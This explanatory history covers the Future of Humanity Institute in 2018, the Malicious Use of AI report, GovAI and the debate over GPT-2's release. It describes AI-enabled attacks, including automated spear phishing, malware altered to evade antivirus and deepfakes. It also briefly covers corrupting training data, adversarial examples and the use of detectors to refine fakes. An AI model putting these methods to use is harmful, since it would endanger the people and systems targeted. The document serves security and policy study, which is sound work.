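# The Future of Humanity Institute in Early 2018: The Malicious Use Report, China's AI Strategy and the Governance of AI Program

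## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what was it building in early 2018?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and dangerous pathogens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. In early 2018, FHI published two reports on the politics and security of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which FHI researchers wrote with colleagues from thirteen other institutions, came out in February and covered the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) came out in March and examined the Chinese government's strategy to lead the world in AI. FHI was also building up a research group to study such questions,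 the Governance of AI Program, which later left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### From human enhancement to AI

Sandberg (2024), who had worked at the institute almost from the start, wrote its fullest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He called it an epitaph and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete.

By his telling, FHI began as a three-year experiment. James Martin, a donor with a strong interest in the risks of the coming century, funded it through the Oxford school now named after him. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning whether and how people should use drugs or other technology to improve their capacities. FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

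AI became FHI's main focus more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The institute's income rose sharply after the book came out.

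By mid-2017 FHI had settled into four research areas. The definitions below come from the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), with an example of staff work in each area that spring.

- *Macrostrategy* was the search for the considerations that most affect what is at stake in humanity's future. Toby Ord was writing a book on existential risk.
- *AI safety* meant computer science techniques for building safer AI systems. Owain Evans and his team had just finished a paper on using human intervention to keep a learning system from catastrophic mistakes during training.
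- *AI strategy* asked how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. Miles Brundage had started a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements about AI safety.
- *Biorisk* was work with institutions to reduce the risk from especially dangerous pathogens. Piers Millett was comparing the cost-effectiveness of different precautions.

FHI was still a modest operation that expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. It estimated that its funds and pledges would last until early 2020 if it made three new hires and grew no further.

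### AI governance, technical safety and dual-use

Of the four areas, AI strategy grew into the Governance of AI Program. Allan Dafoe, the Yale political scientist who came to FHI to set up the program, defined its subject at a machine learning conference in December 2017. *Governing the AI Revolution* described the AI governance problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Technical AI safety is narrower and more like engineering, and concerns how builders can make a given system behave as they intend. Governance covers the builders themselves, their competitors, their customers and the states that regulate or arm them.

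FHI already had safety researchers, and Sandberg explains why it wanted a second group. Even if somebody solved the technical problem, developers would still have to put the solution into practice, which posed separate difficulties. FHI had a formal model of one of them, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a race between AI projects where safety means some loss of capability. If the winner takes everything, each team has reason to rush, because a careful team that finishes second gets nothing. Teams in such a race may not use a safe method even if one exists. Better engineering helps to the extent that it reduces that loss of capability, but it doesn't change the reward for finishing first.

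Deliberate misuse, the subject of the February report, is another difficulty. A technology is dual-use if people can turn it to both beneficial and harmful ends; in arms control the term often has the narrower meaning of civilian and military use. For example, an engineer can use software that finds flaws in other software to repair a program, and an intruder can use it to break in. Technical safety in the sense above offers little protection against misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. Dual-use also complicates openness, the practice of publishing AI research, code and trained models for anyone to use. Sharing may narrow the gap between the strongest developers and everyone else, or it may put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Bostrom addressed this dispute in a 2017 paper, and it has grown since.

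Dafoe argued at the same conference that a technology's risks are worth studying if attention could reduce them. Studying them, he said, does not require believing that the technology will do more harm than good, or even that the risks are probable.

### How the program came together

The Governance of AI Program was the main research program to come out of Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, founded in 2015, according to *Governing AI*, an August 2018 survey of the field by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk. Sandberg puts the centre's start in 2016. The dates may differ only because the funding came before the work began. The Future of Life Institute awarded Bostrom $1.5 million for the centre in July 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a volunteer-written chronology.

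Some of the program's work began before the program had a name. In February 2017 FHI and two Cambridge centres held a two-day workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led to the 2018 report. That spring Brundage and an intern, Clare Lyle, were working on a workshop report about AI and security, and Sebastian Farquhar was contributing to a technical report on the same subject. Farquhar's overview of funding had shown that AI strategy work was growing slowly. The field was short of people, and Brundage wrote a career guide to attract more researchers.

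Dafoe joined in 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the formation of the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, in its review of the last quarter of that year, which it posted in January 2018. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives 2018 as the founding year, and Timelines Wiki lists two launches, one in late 2017 and another in February 2018. Late 2017 is the date to prefer because FHI's own notice is the closest to the event.

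The co-directors wanted to use research and contact with policymakers to steer AI, a potentially transformative technology, toward the common good. They planned to follow existing uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but to concentrate on advanced systems that nobody had yet built. In the abstract of a Future of Life Institute grant, *Governance of AI Programme*, Dafoe argued that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, might arrive within the century. He cited a recent survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He also argued that avoiding the worst outcomes would take new institutions, which very few academics were working to design.

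It is unclear how reliable that survey is, because FHI researchers helped run it and the institute itself cautioned in 2017 that such estimates are subjective and not necessarily accurate as forecasts. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even a much smaller chance of catastrophe would justify a handful of researchers.

The two publications that made the group's name departed somewhat from its declared priority, advanced AI in the future. The February report dealt mainly with the short term, and Ding wrote about China's policies and capabilities at the time. The longer-range thinking went into Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, also published in 2018, a long list of questions meant to orient newcomers to the field.

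### Staff and money

A photograph from the launch, which Sandberg reproduces, shows Bostrom, Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Baobao Zhang, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung, Roxanne Heston, Tanya Singh and Laura Pomarius. Not all nine were researchers, since Singh had joined FHI earlier in 2017 as a temporary administrator and Pomarius as its web officer.

The whole Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was hiring in early 2018, and the governance group was one part of a wider expansion. In January the institute was taking applications for an internship in AI policy and governance and another in AI safety, and was looking for researchers and administrators for the new program. FHI's news page lists two-year research fellowships in AI safety and in macrostrategy directly after the China report. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) advertised for a senior administrator at FHI, with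 a deadline of 20 April. The people who filled the vacancies from these months are harder to trace than the vacancies themselves.

At the end of the year, Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, many of them visitors from universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Leung and Markus Anderljung, both recently appointed project managers, filled one and a half full-time posts between them. Dafoe credited the group with more than ten pieces of research in the year. That is a generous count for five people, and it includes a good deal of shared work, including the February report, which had authors at fourteen institutions, and the survey of AI researchers, which had first appeared in 2017.

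Between 2015 and 2018 FHI and the program received these grants, among others:

| Date | Funder | Sum | Recipient or purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.5 million | Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre | Timelines Wiki |
| September 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Bostrom's project on decisions under radical uncertainty | Timelines Wiki, Sandberg |
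| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $115,652 | Millett's work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Timelines Wiki |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $1,995,425 (about £1.6 million) | FHI, general support | Timelines Wiki |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | FHI | Sandberg |
| By end of 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $276,000 | Governance of AI Program | Dafoe |
| By end of 2018 | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | $250,000 | Joint work with Baobao Zhang | Dafoe |

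The £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had become FHI's most important funder, was about ten times what the institute had expected to spend in 2017. Sandberg describes it as the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The money was for FHI as a whole. Much of it stayed in the bank because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them altogether.

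Outside AI governance, FHI also worked on catastrophic biological risks, and four of its researchers held a side event on them at the annual Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva in December 2017. Later in 2018, the institute started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore the institute's research areas, and began funding doctoral students at Oxford.

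### Program or Centre?

Sources from 2018 give the group different names. The title page of Ding's report, dated March 2018, gives his affiliation as the "Centre for the Governance of AI". But FHI had announced a "Governance of AI Program" two months before, and the Future of Life Institute was still using that name, abbreviated to GovAI, on 30 August. In his report on 2018, Dafoe announced that the group, within FHI, was now called the "Center for the Governance of AI" to signal its growth. "Program" was therefore the official name when both reports came out, and "Center" replaced it late in the year. Somebody may have revised Ding's title page afterwards, or the staff may have been using the new name before they formally adopted it. The independent organisation uses the British spelling, "Centre".

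### Separation and closure

GovAI became independent of Oxford in 2021, by which time it was FHI's largest team. Sandberg writes that it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. A more immediate cause was Dafoe's move to a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford one. FHI stayed at Oxford and shrank. According to its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024), the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", a phrase that Ough's history of the institute, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also highlights. Sandberg illustrates these headwinds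 with a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was difficult. Cherwell also mentioned the controversy around Bostrom, who had apologised in January 2023 for an offensive email he wrote in the 1990s. That may have made FHI harder to defend, but it cannot explain the hiring freeze, which began in 2020.

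## Why did the Malicious Use report expect AI to change security threats?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* bases its argument largely on the cost of attacks. Many attacks take skilled human labour, and the shortage of that labour limits their number. If AI systems can do the work cheaply, more people can attack, they can attack more often, and they can target victims who were not worth the effort before. The report predicts that this will happen unless defenders prepare.

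### How the report came about

Shahar Avin, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Miles Brundage chaired the February 2017 workshop in Oxford, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The first day, the 19th, opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and then the participants split into groups to think up attacks and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the 20th. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, to guide the report's focus.

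The report took a year to draft. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a text, sent it to everyone who had attended the workshop and to outside specialists, and published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 21 February 2018. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Sixteen of them had been at the workshop, which had 36 listed participants. The authors warned that participants did not necessarily endorse the whole report, and that they themselves still disagreed about many things.

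The Malicious Use report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. It focused mostly on machine learning, in which software improves at a task through experience. It considered only deliberate harm, not accidents or indirect effects such as mass unemployment. It also left out races in which developers skimp on safety, though it called that danger real and urgent.

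Some people at the workshop thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the few organisations that would control it. Such power can build up without anybody attacking anyone, so the Malicious Use report, with its narrow scope, covers this concern only briefly.

### From six properties to three changes

The authors started from six properties of AI that matter for security.

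- *Dual-use.* A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives.
- *Efficient and scalable.* A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. A face recognition system can watch many cameras for much less than the wages of human analysts.
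- *Able to exceed humans.* Software already beat the best players at chess and Go, and the authors saw no reason in principle why human performance should be the ceiling for most other tasks.
- *Increasing anonymity and psychological distance.* An assassin with an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene or look at the victim.
- *Quick to spread.* Other researchers could reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. Powerful computers and drones were harder to come by.
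- *Vulnerable in new ways.* An attacker can corrupt the data from which a system learns, or craft an "adversarial example", an input that the system misreads and a person would not. A stop sign with a few altered pixels is the usual illustration.

On this basis, the Malicious Use report predicted that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would change in character. The table breaks these changes into separate predictions and grades the support for each in early 2018.

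| Prediction | Properties behind it | Support in early 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing threats expand** | | |
| More people can carry out an attack | Efficient, quick to spread | Deduced, if AI can do the task |
| Each attacker can strike more often | Scalable | Deduced, on the same condition |
| More people are worth attacking | Efficient, scalable | Deduced, with one partial demonstration |
| Attackers are more willing | Anonymity and distance | Conjecture |
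| **New threats appear** | | |
| Attacks that people could not perform unaided | Able to exceed humans | Demonstrated for imitating voices, conjecture for drone swarms |
| Attacks on AI systems themselves | Vulnerable in new ways | Demonstrated by researchers |
| **The typical attack changes** | | |
| More effective and more finely targeted | Efficient, scalable, able to exceed humans | Deduced, if defences do not keep pace |
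| Harder to trace | Anonymity | Conjecture |
| More often aimed at flaws in AI | Vulnerable in new ways | Deduced, if AI comes into wide use with its flaws unrepaired |

Dual-use has no row of its own because it applies to every row. It is why developers cannot simply avoid building things that attackers would want. The third change partly restates the first. If tailored attacks become cheap, they will make up a larger share of all attacks, and the average attack will be better targeted.

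The deductions are sound, since when something people want becomes easier to get, there is usually more of it. But whether a machine can do the work differs from one attack to another, and can't be deduced from the general properties of AI.

The prediction about willingness has the weakest support. The Malicious Use report pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. It inferred that greater distance could have a large effect on would-be attackers. The operators' stress shows that watching a killing is hard on the person who does it, but not how many people hold back from violence for that reason.

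### The economics of spear phishing

The Malicious Use report used phishing as its main example. In a phishing attack, the attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy in order to get information or money. Spear phishing, which uses information about a particular person to tailor the message to them, works better. It also takes more work, because somebody has to choose a worthwhile target, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. Attackers therefore have to trade scale against effectiveness.

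Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which is in the Malicious Use report's reference list, had already argued that attackers can target everybody when reaching more people takes little extra effort. When each victim takes effort, only people with unusually much to lose are worth attacking, so attackers ignore nearly everyone else. Herley thought this helped explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm.

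The following numbers are invented and only show how the trade-off works. Suppose that each successful deception brings in £100.

| Type of message | Cost per message | Chance of success | Average profit per message | Victim must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | £0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | £0.009 | £10 |
| Tailored by a person | £20 | 1 in 10 | –£10 | £200 |
| Tailored by software | £0.10 | 1 in 20 | £4.90 | £2 |

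The last column is the cost of a message divided by its chance of success. A person's tailored message is a thousand times as likely to work as the generic one, but it loses money on an ordinary victim, so the attacker saves it for people worth more than £200. The software in this example is half as convincing as the person but 200 times cheaper, which makes almost everybody worth targeting. The argument therefore doesn't require AI to write better than a human con artist.

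Researching a victim adds to the cost of an attack. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Software that reads people's public posts could lower that cost. The Malicious Use report added that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

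Herley's research also supplies a good objection. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* points out that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible, partly because the attacker still has to turn access into money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that getting £100 out of each victim's account takes £99 of labour. After that labour, the automated message brings in 5p on average but costs 10p. Automation therefore makes an attack profitable only if the remaining human labour is cheap enough.

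### Digital security

The best evidence that attackers could tailor messages with little effort came from Seymour and Tully, two researchers at the security company ZeroFox. Their 2016 paper, *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, described a program that picked promising targets on Twitter and sent each one a short machine-written message based on subjects they had posted about. Each message contained a tracked link that stood in for a malicious one. In tests on 90 users, the success rate was between 30% and 66%. Seymour and Tully cited rates of 5% to 14% for earlier mass phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing.

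By those figures the trade-off had almost disappeared, but the comparison is loose because the other rates come from other people's studies of different campaigns. Seymour and Tully reported no control group of similar users who received an untailored message, and they designed the program to select people who seemed likely to respond. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that a user will give up a password. Twitter was an easy setting too, because its users expected broken English and shortened links. An earlier program that wrote emails had drawn only 2 responses from 41 messages, although its targets were phishers and presumably warier than most people. The experiment did show that software could carry out the whole process on Twitter, from choosing a target to sending the message.

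The Malicious Use report's evidence on automated hacking included the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2016. Seven machines spent more than eight hours finding and patching flaws in unfamiliar software while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' versions (DARPA, 2016). The winner, Mayhem, then competed against some of the world's best human hackers at the DEF CON conference. DARPA's program manager predicted that it would come last, and it did, with 72,047 points against the winning team's 113,555 (LegitBS, 2016). But Mayhem finished less than 2% behind the team above it and had been ahead of human teams at many points in the game.

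The Malicious Use report acknowledged that Mayhem had fared poorly against people, but still expected rapid improvement, especially from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. That was an extrapolation, because Mayhem's success owed little to learning of any kind. Brumley (2018), who runs the company that built Mayhem, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that 67% of the bugs Mayhem found came from "fuzzing", which means trying out many inputs to see which ones break a program. The rest came from symbolic execution, a way of reasoning about which inputs would lead a program down each possible path. Mayhem still counts as AI under the report's broad definition, which covers any system that does tasks commonly thought to need intelligence.

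Brumley's cost figures support the Malicious Use report better than the contest does, because they suggest that a system that loses to every expert may still be cheap enough to matter. In an earlier study, Mayhem had examined 37,391 programs, at about five minutes each, and found 13,875 new bugs for 28 cents apiece. Working attacks cost $21 each. A leading human hacker had earned $145,000 for three working attacks at a competition in 2016. The prices are not directly comparable, because the human was breaking into the latest web browsers, which their makers had spent a great deal to secure.

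There was also some evidence about learning systems. Two co-authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame, had worked on software that learned to alter malicious programs so that antivirus tools would miss them.

Researchers who wanted to improve security carried out all these demonstrations. The Malicious Use report acknowledged that it had "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks", but noted that such attacks would be hard to recognise, since the victim of a phishing campaign may not know whether a person, a simple script or an AI system was behind it. The report considered real attacks likely soon, if they had not happened already. It cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected AI attacks within a year, though this figure shows little more than the mood of the profession.

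### Physical security

In the physical domain, the Malicious Use report expected automation to let one person do damage that used to take many, for example by launching a large number of armed drones at once. It also expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term. Cheap robots were spreading worldwide, and owners registered more than 670,000 drones in the United States in 2016 and 2017. Defences such as radar and nets were imperfect, and many were too expensive to use outside sites such as airports and military bases.

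The Islamic State had already used commercial drones as weapons. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), published a few months after the Malicious Use report, gives a detailed history of the group's drone programme. In October 2016, explosives hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By spring 2017, the group was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The attacks did not kill large numbers of people, and they had declined sharply by September 2017 as the group lost power.

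The Malicious Use report acknowledged that this threat existed without AI, since people were piloting the drones. The case is good evidence that dual-use hardware spreads quickly and that armed groups will adapt it. The further step to autonomous swarms that recognise faces was conjecture, although the report noted that free software for face detection, navigation and swarming was already easy to find.

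Rassler's history also gives some reason to doubt that such attacks will be hard to trace. A weapons-tracking organisation recovered nine of the group's drones and traced their purchase, and Rassler followed other orders through companies that two brothers had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In an incident invented for the Malicious Use report, however, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a finance minister in Berlin, and police trace the robot only as far as the shop where somebody paid for it in cash. The report presents its scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and this one shows only that a careful buyer could avoid being identified. An attack that needed only copied software would be even harder to trace.

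### Political security

Among political threats, the Malicious Use report focused on surveillance, persuasion and deception, and was most concerned about authoritarian states. Existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but many such governments found it too expensive to make good use of the data. AI could reduce the cost by identifying the video clips worth an official's attention, or the likely leaders of a protest movement. This is the same kind of deduction as the spear phishing argument, applied to governments instead of criminals.

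The evidence on persuasion was weaker. People had apparently used automated social media accounts, or bots, to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election. But people controlled many bots directly or with very simple automation, and the Malicious Use report said it was unclear how successful bots had been at changing minds.

The most striking case was deepfakes, deceptive videos in which software has put one person's face on another person's body. A Reddit user began posting pornographic ones toward the end of 2017, and by mid-January 2018 others had made an easy-to-use application for making them, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. The main forum had more than 91,000 subscribers by the time Reddit banned it, according to BBC figures cited in The Week's *Deepfakes*. VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit*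 (2018) dates the ban to 7 February, two weeks before the Malicious Use report came out. Other popular sites had already taken similar steps, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018). The Malicious Use report, which covered the episode in a late addition, said the crackdown had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less sophisticated users.

These videos were stronger evidence than the laboratory demonstrations, because ordinary people had taken up a new AI technique within weeks and used it on real victims. They are also hard to reconcile with the report's statement that nobody had documented an AI-based attack. That statement was about cyberattacks, but the report's definition of malicious use covers practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, which arguably includes pornography made with a woman's face without her consent. The report noted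 that the forums had clearly labelled the videos as fictitious, and treated them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence, although the women in them had already been harmed.

### Attackers and defenders after five years

The Malicious Use report also looked more than five years ahead, to a time when malicious AI would be common and people would be defending against it, but attackers and defenders would both still need human input. It called confident long-term prediction impossible. It also expected any balance between attackers and defenders to be short-lived, because technology and policy would keep changing.

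Automation helps defenders too. A large email provider can protect all its users with one spam filter and improve it with data from all of them. The organisations with the most to lose, such as governments and major corporations, would probably get good defences early. The Malicious Use report therefore inferred that the most destructive attacks, such as those on facilities for weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely. Small firms, poor states and individuals would depend on whatever protection came with the products they used. That could mean relying more on the largest technology companies, which would add to the concentration of power that worried some workshop participants.

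The Malicious Use report said it would probably prove much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from intrusion. It offered little support for this beyond the observation that even cybersecurity experts can fall for spear phishing. A plausible reason is that a software company can send the same fix to every copy of a program, and nobody can do that for people. The contrast is not sharp, though. Spam filters protect people from manipulation by stopping messages before they see them, and many computers stay open to simple attacks because their owners never install the fixes.

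## What did the Malicious Use report recommend, and how has it held up?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains few detailed remedies. Its authors regarded it as exploratory, and preferred pointing out areas for further study to making specific proposals that might not work. They made four general recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI.
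- AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses and the general public.

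The first two recommendations respond to a vicious circle that worried people at the workshop. Policymakers who know little about the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear such rules, or damage to their field's reputation, may then avoid the subject, which keeps policymakers uninformed.

The Malicious Use report also named four areas for research. One was what AI developers could learn from cybersecurity, especially from red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find the weak points. Two others were promoting a culture of responsibility among researchers and finding technical and policy solutions, such as better privacy protection. The remaining area, different models of openness, caused most of the argument.

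### Three alternatives to full openness

In 2018 machine learning researchers usually published their findings, often with source code. The Malicious Use report described clear benefits of this openness, but raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons. It proposed studying three possible arrangements.

One proposal was for reviewers to assess the risks of research in sensitive areas, such as attacks on AI systems, before publication and decide how much to release. Biologists and computer security researchers already did this. The Malicious Use report raised the possibility that it would be premature in AI, since few critical systems used the technology yet and nobody had a good understanding of which research mattered most for security.

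Under central access, a provider keeps the system on its own computers and customers send it requests. For example, customers can use its image recognition without getting the technical details, and the provider can refuse service to anyone who abuses it. The Malicious Use report questioned how long this would work, because computing power, data and expertise would spread and more people could build their own systems.

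Finally, researchers could share some results only within a trusted group, whose members would have to meet standards of ethics and information security. Such a group might use new hacking techniques to find flaws in software without handing the techniques to everyone.

All three arrangements let somebody decide who gets the technology, and the Malicious Use report warns that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than security requires, for instance when the real motive is commercial. It also says that anyone who restricts publication should give their reasons publicly, so that others can evaluate them.

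The warning has held up well. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders had no way to tell how much each reason counted.

### Reception and criticism

Dafoe counted more than 50 outlets that covered the Malicious Use report, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Many journalists liked the scenarios. SiliconANGLE's *It's true, says new report* (2018) compared them to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, Vanian (2018) told *Fortune* readers that the report's concerns were practical and not about robots taking over.

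Two of the organisations behind the report emphasised different things. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's main concern was that computers are too insecure to be a good platform for important AI systems, and its short statement did not mention restrictions on publishing. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) listed risk assessment before publication and selective sharing among the possible solutions.

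The charge of alarmism fits the publicity better than the report. A University of Cambridge text (2018) referred to a "clear and present danger" and to forecasts for the next decade, and *Top experts warn against 'malicious use' of AI* (Hood, 2018) gave a horizon of five to ten years. The report looked only five years ahead and warned that some of its scenarios might turn out to be technically impossible in that time. But it also used a robot assassin to illustrate its argument, so the headlines were predictable.

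Jon Collins, a British technology analyst, made a better objection in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). Risk is probability multiplied by impact, he wrote, and the report had estimated neither. It had only called things "plausible". Collins was right, because without probabilities a reader can't tell which threats to deal with first, and can't easily check the forecasts afterwards, since almost any increase in attacks would confirm them. The authors had no record of AI attacks to calculate frequencies from, but they could have given their own estimates.

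Other critics thought the ideas about openness would do harm. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, told E-Commerce Times (*AI's Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report*) that the ideas could slow AI development, and that few people were trying to use AI for bad purposes. The report partly shared his first concern, asking policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits were commensurate. His second point overlooks the report's main argument, that automation would multiply both attackers and attacks.

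Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* wrongly described the report as a call to keep AI in the hands of a select few. The article also argued that restrictions wouldn't stop attackers. The report had already conceded that well-resourced attackers could steal code through espionage, and hoped mainly to hinder less capable ones. But Futurism also pointed out that outsiders need to examine AI systems to find faults such as racial bias. The Malicious Use report discusses how openness benefits researchers, but says little about its value for holding developers to account.

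Alan Smeaton, a professor at Dublin City University, said in Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018) that the report was valuable but that regulating uses of AI was impossible because nobody could anticipate them. The report did anticipate at least one use, voice cloning for fraud. Criminals were doing this by the following year, even though fraud was already illegal.

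### GPT-2 and the question of influence

In April 2018, less than two months after the Malicious Use report, OpenAI published a charter in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. The timing suggests that the report influenced the charter, but the charter does not mention the report, and OpenAI described its contents as a strategy it had refined over two years. Three OpenAI employees also helped write the report, so similar ideas in the two documents may have come from the same people.

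In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a version about 8% of the full size. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared, including misleading news, impersonation and phishing. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what happened, and it shared the largest ones early with selected partners. It had released the full model by the end of the year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) gave "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one of the reasons.

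That finding doesn't show whether the caution was justified. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. The delay was short because two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. OpenAI had expected that some researchers could do this, and said it wanted to give the field more time for discussion.

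Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the Malicious Use report, were three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The seven thanked Dafoe and Ding for comments on a draft, though they quoted OpenAI's charter as the precedent for their decision. It is reasonable to think that work on the report shaped how these people thought about publication, but no document shows that OpenAI would have released GPT-2 in full without it.

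Citations are easier to find. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, quoted the report's recommendations and then made a case for releasing the model. The recommendations were general enough for both sides of the debate over GPT-2's release to accept. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, held a dinner with OpenAI. Guests played a company's review panel and decided whether to publish an imaginary breakthrough. They were practising risk assessment before publication, but the organisers said the GPT-2 decision had inspired the exercise.

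### Does publishing AI research help attackers more than defenders?

Dafoe returned to the openness question with Toby Shevlane, a law researcher at Oxford. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication makes misuse more or less harmful.

How much publishing a discovery helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders to benefit, a fix must also exist and be cheap enough to spread.

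In computer security these conditions usually favour publication, because a software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In the 2019 fraud, criminals telephoned a company using a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up.

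Software that detects AI output offers limited protection. Catching cloned voices might require monitoring phone calls and accepting false alarms about real ones. Attackers can also use a detector to make their fakes harder to catch. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and a detector for its articles. After the team discarded the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

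Shevlane and Dafoe added that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which gain less from publication because they are more likely than attackers to make the same discovery themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

This complicates the Malicious Use report's advice to borrow from computer security, although the report limited that advice to cases "where applicable". Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, used the same analogy to justify releasing his own team's model immediately.

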